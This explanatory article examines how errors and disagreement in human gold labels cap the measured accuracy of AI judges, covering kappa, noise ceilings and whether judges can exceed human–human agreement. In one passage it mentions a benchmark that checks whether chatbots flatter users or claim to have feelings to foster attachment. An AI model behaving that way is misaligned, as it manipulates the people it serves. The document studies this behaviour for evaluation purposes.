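# Noise in Human Gold Labels and the Limit It Sets on Measured AI Judge Accuracy

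## Gold labels, human agreement and what a judge's score measures

An AI judge is a language model that grades another AI system's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use judges because human readers are slow and expensive. A team comparing ten versions of a chatbot on several thousand questions can rarely pay experts to read every answer, but a language model can read them overnight. Reward models, which do a similar job during training, learn from records of which answers people preferred and then give each new answer a numerical score. Researchers often test judges and reward models on the same benchmarks.

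Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Annotators label each item in a set, and the researchers settle on one label per item to treat as correct. This is the gold label. The judge's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives the gold label, so a judge that does so on 850 of 1,000 items scores 85%.

Gold labels contain mistakes, and on some items the human annotators could not agree on an answer. If a judge matches the gold labels 85% of the time, the other 15% mixes the judge's errors with items whose labels are wrong or disputed.

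### Items and gold labels

A pairwise preference item shows the judge a question and two answers and asks which answer is better. Land and Bikel (2026) examined four judge benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Three use pairs, and the fourth, RewardBench 2, offers four answers. Other items ask only whether an answer is correct. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests memory in AI agents, the judge's yes or no matched the human label on 92.67% of 300 such items. The other common type asks for a numerical rating. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three annotators score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then had 54 language models do the same.

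Even small scoring rules affect a judge's score, apart from any problems with the labels. Judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page, so in *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) show the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped. They give no credit if the judge picks answer A one time and answer B the other, reasoning that it is guessing.

The cheapest gold label comes from a single annotator. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots react when a user disagrees with them, had one expert label 320 responses and scored its AI judge against those labels. With several annotators per item, researchers can take the majority label (or, for ratings, an average or median). Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that some researchers call the majority label a "silver label", a fair reminder that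 a vote is only a proxy for the truth.

An adjudicated label comes from a further review of the item, usually after annotators disagree. *AMA-Bench* used a third annotator when needed to settle an item. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, took the median of three experts' scores and sent disagreements to a consensus review.

Researchers can also set gold labels by rule instead of using annotators. Tan and colleagues took hard exam, maths and coding questions that had an automatic checker and sampled several answers to each from one strong model, GPT-4o. They kept the questions with both passing and failing answers, then paired a passing answer with a failing one and labelled the passing answer as gold. Because the checker rejected some correct answers over formatting, they had a second model recheck the answers and discarded those on which the model and the checker disagreed.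 One subset of *RewardBench* (2024) uses a looser rule, pairing answers from a model that wins about 95% of its comparisons with answers from a model that wins 50%. People verified those pairs by hand.

Assigning gold labels by rule is cheap, but it produces mistakes that no attentive person would make. Land and Bikel found an item on business etiquette in Japan whose gold answer states that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. The rejected answer covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

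Researchers can turn the same human votes into different gold labels. The 2023 benchmark MT-Bench comes with 3,355 human votes on 1,814 comparisons of chatbot answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured a judge's accuracy on only the 1,132 comparisons with unanimous votes and no tie. It measured the judge's average error on all 1,814, using the mean vote as the label. The smaller set leaves out every comparison on which people disagreed, and those are probably the hard ones. MT-Bench also has fewer than two votes per comparison on average, so some of the "unanimous" labels must rest on a single person's vote.

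### Percent agreement, kappa and correlation

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. A judge's accuracy is its percent agreement with the gold labels. Percent agreement can be high by chance. If an annotator marks 90% of answers as correct, and a judge marks 90% as correct without reading any of them, the two will agree on about 82% of items.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

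κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the agreement that the researcher observed and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To get Pₑ, take each label in turn, multiply the share of items to which one labeller gives it by the share to which the other gives it, and add up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here are two invented judges, each with 100 items and one annotator:

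| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator both mark "correct" | 45 | 80 |
| Judge "correct", annotator "incorrect" | 5 | 10 |
| Judge "incorrect", annotator "correct" | 15 | 10 |
| Judge and annotator both mark "incorrect" | 35 | 0 |
| Percent agreement (Pₒ) | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement (Pₑ) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

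Both judges agree with the annotator on 80 items. Judge B never agrees with the annotator that an answer is bad, which lowers its kappa.

Kappa can also be misleading in the other direction, when nearly all the labels are the same. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that run ticket-hall kiosks, compared a judge with two human raters on a three-point scale. One rater gave the top score to 89 of 100 items. That rater and the judge agreed on 69% of items, yet their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is usual for ratings, was 0.02. Kappa was low because the labels varied so little that chance alone accounts for most of the agreement, not because the ratings were chaotic. Percent agreement and kappa are best read together.

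For ratings, many researchers report a correlation instead. Pearson's r is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's ρ is the same measure computed on ranks. A constant offset between the two sets of scores changes neither measure. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that consistently scores about 0.3 points lower than the annotators can have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

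None of these measures shows that a label is right. Annotators who misread an instruction in the same way will agree perfectly. This problem is Harvey and colleagues' main criticism of how the field checks its data. Teams rely on agreement because it is easy to compute and because they usually have no correct answers to check the labels against.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements happen because an annotator makes a mistake, such as marking a sarcastic review as positive because it contains the word "great". The annotation team members whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly described good-faith errors like this, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as going by keywords.

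Annotators also set different thresholds, so two people can see the same merits in an answer and still give it a 3 and a 4. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators scored answers in Korean from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer, after half an hour of training. Two annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by one point another 30.7% of the time. A coarser scale hides some of these differences. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), average agreement between reviewers rose from 69.3% to 75.6% when the researchers grouped scores into buckets.

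Missing expertise is a different problem because it can leave every annotator wrong at once. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give an item that asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics might be persuaded by the answer's confidence and the famous name. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark with an automatic checker because, they argue, crowd workers short of time drift towards longer or more plausible-sounding answers on hard questions.

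Some items don't determine a single correct label. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives two examples. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator can defensibly mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation. Better instructions would settle this. The other example is a post that contains a reclaimed slur. Nobody can tell whether it is hate speech without knowing who wrote it, and the annotator doesn't have that information.

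Finally, people want different things. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model in the data of Zhang and colleagues wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators split over which was better. Zhang and colleagues looked at two large sets of preference labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs. When they read through samples of these by hand, length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and outright errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%. (One disagreement can have several causes.)

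Slips and missing expertise produce label noise, meaning labels that differ from a correct one. Ambiguity and taste produce human label variation, where there may be no correct label. Differing thresholds can produce either. If the rubric defines a 4, one of the two annotators is wrong, and otherwise neither is. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation. This matters for gold labels because a vote among three annotators removes most random slips but not a mistake all three make, such as falling for the Sieve of Eratosthenes.

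### Mislabelled items and the three "ceilings"

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairwise items and 10 of them carry the wrong gold label. A judge that picks the better answer every time matches 90 labels and scores 90%, while a judge that scores 100% has picked the worse answer on 10 items. A score of 90% could also come from a judge that matched all 10 wrong labels and missed 10 of the 90 correct ones, which would make its true accuracy 80%.

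The 90% in this example is the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect judge could get against noisy labels. Researchers also use "ceiling" for at least two other numbers, and a judge can exceed both.

Human–human agreement, how often two annotators give the same item the same label, is sometimes treated as a ceiling on a judge's score. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, calls the correlation between its experts (0.638) a "consensus ceiling" and reports that its judge reached 0.643 with the experts. The judge came out above the supposed ceiling, though the comparison covers only 15 sampled items, so the gap means very little. *ELBench* also describes its judge as approaching a human–human ceiling, with a kappa of 0.83. However, it compared the judge with the experts' median after a consensus review, while human–human agreement compares one expert with another,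 and an individual's scores are noisier and so harder to match.

The other is one annotator's agreement with the group. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) measures how far each of three annotators' ratings is from the median of all three and calls the result the human–human ceiling. The judge's average distance from individual annotators was 0.77 points, 0.15 more than the annotators' distance from the median. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because each annotator's rating, unlike the judge's, helps set the median, which lowers the human figure. Leave-one-out agreement avoids the problem by comparing each annotator only with the combined label of the others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version of this method. They remove one annotator at a time and test whether the judge or the removed annotator agrees better with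 the remaining ones.

Estimates of the noise ceiling are rarer, since they require an assumption about how annotators make mistakes. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, gives one. Its annotators agreed pairwise on 71.69% of items with three possible labels. If all annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, split evenly between the two wrong labels, each is right about 83.9% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 83.9% against a single annotator, roughly twelve points above human–human agreement.

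A simpler case shows how far apart these figures can be. Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Each annotator matches the majority of the three, which includes their own vote, on 84%. A perfect judge scores 80% against a single annotator and about 90% against the majority. So a judge that scores 75% against one annotator is above the 68% human–human agreement but below the 80% a perfect judge would get.

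The choice of label changes real scores by similar amounts. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots support people in a crisis, the same panel of three AI judges had a kappa of 0.732 with individual clinicians and 0.821 with the clinicians' majority label. The clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.640.

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Some treat human–human agreement as the most one can ask of a judge. Others hold that a judge can exceed it, because two annotators' mistakes lower human–human agreement while only one annotator's mistakes lower the judge's score. A third group would find the wrong gold labels and replace them. A fourth thinks that much of the disagreement was never error, so a single gold label misdescribes such items. Much of the argument depends on two questions. The first is whether judges make the same mistakes as annotators.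 If they do, a judge can earn credit for matching wrong labels, and its score will be too high. The second is how much a strong model's disagreement with a gold label counts as evidence that the label is wrong.

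## The view that human–human agreement is the ceiling

Suppose two trained annotators follow the same guidelines to mark 1,000 answers as acceptable or not, and they agree on 800. The label for each of the other 200 depends on which annotator read the answer, so, the argument goes, those items have no stable correct label for a judge to find. A judge that matches 900 gold labels must have matched at least 100 of the 200. It could have done so by luck, since a coin toss would match about 100, or by learning habits of the particular annotators who supplied the labels, which won't carry over to the next team. On this view, the points above 80% are no evidence that the judge grades well in either case.

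This argument holds only if the disagreement comes from the items and not from annotators' slips. Its best support is self-agreement, which is how often an annotator gives the same item the same label twice. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016), 83 annotators labeled 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive, and about 15% of the tweets were labeled twice. On English tweets, two different annotators gave the same label 67.5% of the time, while a single annotator repeated their own label only 78.2% of the time. It seems harsh to mark a judge down for missing a label that the annotator would change on another day. But self-agreement doesn't show whether an annotator changed a label because the tweet was undecidable or because their attention lapsed.

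### Where the claim came from

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the study that had established human–human agreement as the ceiling. They searched the language processing literature themselves and also asked a professional search service to search it. They found many papers that asserted the claim, but none of them cited a source for it.

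The statements they collected don't all mean the same thing. Resnik and Lin wrote that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance", which is a limit on the test. If the labels leave the right answer unclear on 20% of the items, a researcher can't tell whether a system at 90% is really better than one at 80%. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote of "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier", which is a limit on how accurate the systems can be.

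An early use of the idea was narrower than either. Ngai and Yarowsky (2001), in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, studied chunking, which means marking the simple noun phrases in a sentence ("the man" in "the man ran"). Seven computer science graduate students practised for about 15 minutes, then labelled 500 sentences each, followed by 100 test sentences. Ngai and Yarowsky scored the test labels against the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated newspaper text. The scores ranged from 83.86 to 92.92 on the F-measure, which combines the share of marked phrases that were correct with the share of correct phrases that the annotator found.

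Ngai and Yarowsky called each student's accuracy against a gold standard an effective upper bound on any system trained on that student's labels, and the systems they trained came close to it. The bound did not measure the students' agreement with one another, and it applied only to systems that learned from their labels. When the same chunking program learned from the Treebank's own labels, its published score was 92.0, higher than five of the seven students' scores, though it wasn't measured on the same 100 sentences. Most AI judges never train on the labels of the annotators who check them, so this bound has little relevance to them.

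By the 2010s, researchers were using human–human agreement to decide when a benchmark was finished. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, call this an "established principle" and cite Resnik and Lin, among others, for the practice. Resnik and Lin had written that it was "generally agreed". On WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, one model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.713 with the average human rating, while pairs of annotators correlated at only 0.611.

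If human–human agreement is the ceiling, models' scores on WordSim-353 meant that measuring word similarity was nearly a solved problem. Hill and colleagues didn't believe it, because nobody could yet generate a dictionary or thesaurus automatically and trust the result. They blamed the test, because its instructions were ambiguous and annotators had rated "coffee" and "cup" as more similar than "car" and "train". They built a new set for which 500 paid English speakers rated similarity alone. Existing models scored well below human–human agreement on it, which *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) puts at 0.67. Hill and colleagues also noticed that the comparison was uneven, since a model is compared with the average of all the annotators, while the human–human figure of 0.611 for WordSim-353 compares one annotator with another.

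Mozetič and colleagues went further and tested the ceiling as a hypothesis. They trained classifiers on most of the labelled tweets and tested them on the rest. They measured people and classifiers alike with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. (The version they used penalises a mix-up of positive and negative four times as heavily as a mix-up of either with neutral.) These are the eleven datasets for which they had both human–human agreement and a classifier:

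| Dataset | Self-agreement | Human–human agreement | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| English | 0.739 | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| Environmental issues | 0.720 | 0.510 | 0.397 |
| Slovenian | 0.683 | 0.485 | 0.443 |
| Dow Jones stocks | 0.815 | 0.438 | 0.475 |
| Bulgarian | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.375 |
| German | 0.666 | 0.344 | 0.425 |
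| Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian | 0.763 | 0.329 | 0.465 |
| Albanian | 0.447 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Spanish | 0.245 | 0.121 | 0.110 |

The Polish results are consistent with a ceiling. The classifier improved until it had about 150,000 tweets, then levelled off slightly below the level of agreement between annotators. The English classifier had fewer tweets, was still improving and remained well below annotator agreement. However, five of the six classifiers that Mozetič and colleagues compared were variants of one method, and all six used the same kind of text features, so the Polish plateau may reflect a limit of the method rather than of the labels.

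The German classifier and the joint Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian classifier scored well above human–human agreement. Mozetič and colleagues give a reasonable explanation for both results. Two annotators of very different quality had labelled over 90% of the German tweets. In the joint set, the agreement figure of 0.329 comes only from Serbian tweets, and a single, fairly consistent annotator had labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian ones. The figure therefore doesn't describe most of the labels on which the classifier was tested. A classifier for Croatian alone reached 0.590, presumably in part by learning that annotator's habits. Defenders of the ceiling suspect the same of any high score. The natural limit for such a system is the annotator's self-agreement, which was 0.781 for Croatian. No classifier in the table scored above its annotators' self-agreement.

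Mozetič and colleagues concluded that human–human agreement below 0.4 is too low to serve as a bound, which rules out the German, Bulgarian and joint datasets as counterexamples to the ceiling. The stock-market tweets remain, but there the classifier was only slightly ahead of human agreement. When annotators double-labelled many more of those tweets the next year, their agreement rose to 0.482, just above the classifier. But Mozetič and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold after looking at these same datasets, so the datasets can't also be used to test it.

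### Human–human agreement as a pass mark for judges

People who build AI judges now seldom argue that human–human agreement is the ceiling. They mostly use it as a pass mark, and accept a judge that comes close to it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, test whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks a given rule. To check the judge, they had three pairs of people label 90 replies, with one pair on each reply. The two people in a pair agreed on 88.9% of replies (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). Because this gap is small, Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

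This is a fair description of the figures, but it doesn't follow that the judge has little room to improve. The labels are yes or no, so when two annotators split, the judge matches exactly one of them. The annotators split on 10 of the 90 replies. A judge that sided with them every time they agreed would have matched 170 of the 180 labels, or 94.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 156, which means it contradicted both annotators on 7 of the 80 replies where they agreed.

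Huang and colleagues then ran a larger check on 180 new replies, spread evenly over nine rules. The gap grew, with a kappa of 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 between people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been level with Claude Opus 4.6 on the earlier 90 replies, dropped from 0.72 to 0.59, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on the sample.

The results for single rules are more useful than the pooled kappa, which averages a rule on which the judge could not have done better with one on which it did badly. On flattery, the annotators had a stable answer, agreeing on 18 of 20 replies, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, it contradicted both annotators on 5 of those 18. On replies in which a chatbot might be claiming emotions, the judge agreed with the annotators 92.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other 85% of the time.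 It never contradicted the annotators when they agreed, so 92.5% was the highest score available. These samples are small, and with twenty replies per rule, a single reply moves human–human agreement by five points.

### When annotators nearly always agree

The clearest use of human–human agreement is to rule out noisy labels as the explanation for a judge's low score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) asked nine people to score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939. Two small judges that can run on a local machine scored the same answers, but their scores correlated with the annotators' average at only 0.275 (LLaMA-3-8B) and 0.340 (Qwen2.5-7B). LLaMA-3-8B also scored the answers an average of 23 points higher than the annotators did.

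The annotators agreed so closely that noise in their labels can explain almost none of the gap, and Tiwari draws much the same conclusion. The maths results support this: LLaMA-3-8B's scores had almost no relation to the annotators' (0.026), while those of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, had a much stronger one (0.506). The human scores must therefore have contained a pattern that a small judge could detect.

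Tiwari also ran each judge three times on every answer, which gives a measure similar to a human rater's self-agreement. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA-3-8B agreed less with people.

This is a favourable case for the method. All the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and its failures may have been unusually easy to score. The two judges are also small and dated, so their results are weak evidence about the judges that developers use today.

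### The strict claim and the weak claim

Systems can score above human–human agreement, so it is not a strict ceiling. The WordSim-353 model did, as did Claude Opus 4.6 on emotional expression, and Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers. A judge can do it with no skill on the disputed items. In the opening example, one that gets the 800 agreed items right and tosses a coin on the rest will score about 90%.

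There is decent evidence for the weaker claim that low human–human agreement predicts low system scores. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, agreement and system score had a Spearman correlation of 0.513, and systems scored below the annotators by a median of about 0.14. In the table of tweets and comments above, the Spearman correlation between human–human agreement and the classifier's score is 0.80, but it falls to 0.63 without the badly labelled Albanian and Spanish sets.

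Low agreement between annotators predicts a low score much better than high agreement predicts a high one. Models did worse on SimLex-999 than on WordSim-353, even though annotators agreed more on SimLex-999. Tiwari's annotators agreed almost perfectly, and the judges still did badly.

It is also unclear why judges' scores correlate with human agreement. Noisy labels lower the measured score of any judge, however good. But items that people disagree on may simply be hard, in which case the judge is making real mistakes on them. Cleaner labels would raise the score in the first case but not in the second, and a developer can't tell from the correlation which case applies.

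The difference matters because people use the ceiling to decide when to stop labelling data or improving a system. Mozetič and colleagues advise that once a classifier is close enough to human–human agreement, more labelling isn't worthwhile, at least until the topic changes. They describe their roughly 200,000 Polish tweets as overkill. Boguslav and Cohen worry about the opposite mistake, in which developers wrongly believe that a system can't get any better. Huang and colleagues could have stopped at 0.71 against 0.76. They found the judge's trouble with flattery only because they went on to check each rule separately.

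## The view that a judge can exceed human–human agreement

On this view, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than a second annotator should agree with the first annotator more often than the second does, so its score should exceed human–human agreement.

### The arithmetic for yes-or-no labels

Suppose every item has a correct label, yes or no, and every annotator gives it with the same probability h, the annotator accuracy. Suppose also that mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake on an item makes nobody else more likely to get it wrong. Two annotators agree when both are right, which has probability h × h, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − h) × (1 − h). Two wrong annotators always agree, because there is only one wrong label to give. So

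human–human agreement = h² + (1 − h)²

The same reasoning applies to a judge whose true accuracy is a:

judge's score against one annotator = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (a − h)(2h − 1). If annotators are right more than half the time, 2h − 1 is positive, so the judge scores above human–human agreement exactly when a is greater than h.

A judge that agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as accurate as one annotator, which may be well short of perfect. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They labelled the texts themselves, without discussing hard cases, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the three researchers about as often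 as the researchers agreed with each other. By the formula, those models are roughly as good as one careful PhD student. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the result similarly, though they attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts and coding rules. Where a text has no correct label, h has no clear meaning.

A perfect judge has a = 1, so it scores h against one annotator. This noise ceiling for single labels is higher than human–human agreement unless the annotators are perfect or no better than chance. The gap is widest when annotators are right 75% of the time. Two such annotators agree on 62.5% of items, while a perfect judge would match each of them on 75%.

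The ceiling rises further against a majority label. A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right (h³) or when exactly two are (3h²(1 − h)), which adds up to

accuracy of a majority of three = 3h² − 2h³

This figure is the score of a perfect judge against the majority label, and it replaces h in the formula for any other judge.

Take annotators who agree with each other 75% of the time. Solving h² + (1 − h)² = 0.75 gives an h of about 0.854. (The equation also has a solution at 0.146, for annotators who are nearly always wrong.) The scores are then:

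| | Against one annotator | Against a majority of three other people |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator, 85.4% accurate | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge, 90% accurate | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Perfect judge | 85.4% | 94.2% |

The 90% judge's score against one annotator is about three points above human–human agreement but almost 12 points below the judge's true accuracy. A perfect judge scored against one annotator and the 90% judge scored against a majority both get 85.4%. A reported score of 85% is hard to interpret unless the researchers also say how many annotators labeled each item.

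Noise of this kind shrinks the gap between two judges but doesn't change which of them is ahead. If one judge is five points more accurate than another, it will score about 3.5 points higher against one annotator and 4.4 points higher against a majority of three. A majority label separates the judges better on each item than a single label does, but it costs three times as much. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that a team using a fixed budget of noisy labels to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers should label more items once each. In this example, the budget for 3,000 single labels buys only 1,000 majority labels, and it would take about 1,900 majority labels to separate the two judges as well.

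### Counting an annotator's own vote

*GroupTravelBench* compared its judge with annotators whose own ratings had helped determine the group's median, which put the judge at a disadvantage. Majority labels create the same disadvantage, and its size is easy to calculate for yes-or-no items.

When an annotator's own vote counts toward a majority of three, the annotator disagrees with that majority only if both of the others vote the other way, which has probability h(1 − h). In the 75% example that is 12.5%, so the annotator scores 87.5%. The judge scored 85.4% against the majority of three, so it appears about two points worse than a human. Against a majority of three other people, the same annotator would score about 81%, so the judge appears about four points better. The second comparison is the right one, because the judge is correct on 90% of items and the annotator on 85.4%.

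This bonus doesn't depend on the annotators making independent mistakes. With three annotators and two labels, the annotators' average score against their own majority is always (1 + human–human agreement) / 2. If all three chose labels by coin toss, then on average they would agree with each other half the time and score 75% against their majority, while any judge would score 50%.

Leave-one-out agreement removes the advantage an annotator gets from helping to set the gold label. With one of three annotators left out, the other two will sometimes disagree, and the simplest fix is to use only the items on which they agree. In the example, the left-out annotator scores 83.3% on those items and the judge 87.7%. Both figures are higher than before because these items have the most reliable labels, but they rank the annotator and the judge correctly.

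Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, in the judge's favour, by scoring the judge against a combined label and people only against each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) validated three AI judges this way on 135 submissions, using labels combined from five experts:

| Score | Judge with combined label (kappa) | Pairs of experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
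| Memorization | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure (weighted kappa) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

The paper concludes that judge–human agreement is comparable to human–human agreement on every score. But the judge was compared with the experts' combined label, which should have been easier to match than a single expert's. On validity, the judge agreed with the combined label only as much as the pair of experts who agreed least did with each other, so it is probably less accurate than the experts there. The paper also reports the judge's agreement with each expert individually (kappas of 0.66 to 0.88), and those are the right figures to compare with the agreement between experts.

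### Real systems above human–human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen searched about 100 papers and collected 20 systems, all of which scored above human–human agreement. They discarded papers in which human–human agreement was higher than the system's score, and papers that never discussed how the two related. Six papers remained, four of them biomedical. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks in patient records and detecting lies in courtroom testimony. Across the 20 systems, median human–human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

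A search like this can show that such systems exist, but not how common they are. Some of the comparisons also favor the systems. Nearly all the system scores were F-measures, which don't correct for chance agreement, while researchers often measure human agreement with kappa, which does. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison by arguing that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero. Their argument is fair for marking names in a text, where annotators leave nearly every possible phrase unmarked, but not for a yes-or-no question such as whether a witness is lying.

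They also argue that the results can't be flukes, because human–human agreement and system score correlate at 0.807 across these 20 systems. This argument is weaker than it looks, because selection alone can produce a correlation. If someone drew pairs of random numbers and kept only those in which the second number was larger, the numbers in the remaining pairs would correlate at nearly 0.5.

The most convincing case is a 2015 contest in which systems extracted timelines of events from Mayo Clinic medical records. Many systems matched or exceeded the agreement between the two annotators. A few also exceeded the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator, who decided the final labels. This is a harder test because systems and annotators are both scored against the same labels. Adjudicators also usually start from the annotators' labels, which would have raised the annotators' scores, just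 as an annotator's own vote raises their agreement with a majority label.

### Simulated annotators and a simple model

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated the whole process in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, because they thought real examples had too many quirks to settle whether a model can exceed human–human agreement. Each item in their first experiment is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators each mark the item as positive with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50% at x = 0 and about 88% at x = 2. Each annotator labels a different set of 500 training items. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns from all 1,000 labels and then classifies 100 test items that both annotators have also labelled.

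Over 100 runs, the model's average F-measure against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The model had learned only from the annotators' noisy labels, but their random errors largely cancelled out over 1,000 labels, so it could estimate well where positive becomes more likely than negative. It then consistently chose the label it estimated to be more likely, whereas the annotators still made random errors.

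In this simulation, the correct answer is defined only by what annotators tend to say. The model scores higher by giving the more likely answer, and it could do the same on a matter of taste by predicting the popular choice. So a score above human–human agreement can mean that a judge predicts this group's answers more reliably than individual members do, even if its judgment is no better than theirs.

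The two annotators are also statistically identical, so they could equally be one person labelling the test items twice. Richie and colleagues point out that the result applies to self-agreement too. So self-agreement, the fallback limit for the tweet classifiers, isn't a strict ceiling either.

Their second experiment adds complications that might be expected to help the humans:

- The annotators can have different thresholds, so that one says "positive" more readily than the other.
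- They can be more consistent, which raises their agreement to levels that real projects report.
- Their judgments can depend on a second number that the model never sees, with a weight of 0.25 or 0.5 relative to x.
- The model can be noisy too, choosing labels at random according to its estimated probabilities.

Richie and colleagues ran all 54 combinations 400 times each. The model came out ahead in 46 and lost in eight. (One of the 46 should really be a tie, since there the model is just a noisy copy of two identical annotators.)

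All eight losses came when the annotators used information the model lacked, and in seven of them the model was also noisy. In the eighth, a noise-free model lost to two highly consistent annotators who shared a threshold and gave the hidden number a weight of 0.5. The model's lead grew when the annotators' thresholds differed, because it learned a compromise between them and was closer to each than they were to one another. The model also won in the case Richie and colleagues single out as realistic, which had a human–human kappa of 0.61, a small difference in thresholds and a weight of 0.25 on the hidden number.

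The conditions under which a model falls short of human–human agreement are easy to recognise in AI judges. Tiwari's two small judges scored far below annotators who agreed almost perfectly, presumably because the judges missed things in the answers that every person noticed. A judge that doesn't know the mathematics in an answer, or can't see the context that annotators had, has the same disadvantage. Most judges also never train on the labels of the people who check them, so they can't average out those people's slips, as the logistic regression did, and their accuracy has to come from another source.

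Richie and colleagues think the belief that human–human agreement sets a ceiling has cost money. Without that belief, they argue, WordSim-353 could have kept guiding research, and Hill and colleagues would have had less need to pay for SimLex-999. This is only partly persuasive as a criticism of SimLex-999, because a higher ceiling wouldn't have fixed WordSim-353's ambiguous instructions.

### Certifying a system as better than the average annotator

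The rule that a judge is more accurate than the annotators if it exceeds human–human agreement holds only when the annotators are equally accurate. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and the other 65%, an average of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 63.5% of items. A judge that is right 75% of the time, also with independent mistakes, agrees with the better annotator on 72.5% of items and the worse one on 57.5%, an average of 65%. The judge's average agreement is higher than the 63.5% between the annotators, but its accuracy is lower than their 80% average.

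*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) presents a test that doesn't assume annotators are equally accurate or make independent mistakes. The test sets an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the system's accuracy, using only the human labels. If the system's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the system is more accurate than the average annotator, even though the correct labels are unknown.

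The upper bound assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. This is plausible, since easy items tend to be easy for everyone. Two annotators with accuracy h are then both right, and so agree, on at least a fraction h² of the items. Therefore h can't exceed the square root of human–human agreement. In the 75% example the bound is √0.75, or 86.6%, slightly above the true accuracy of 85.4%.

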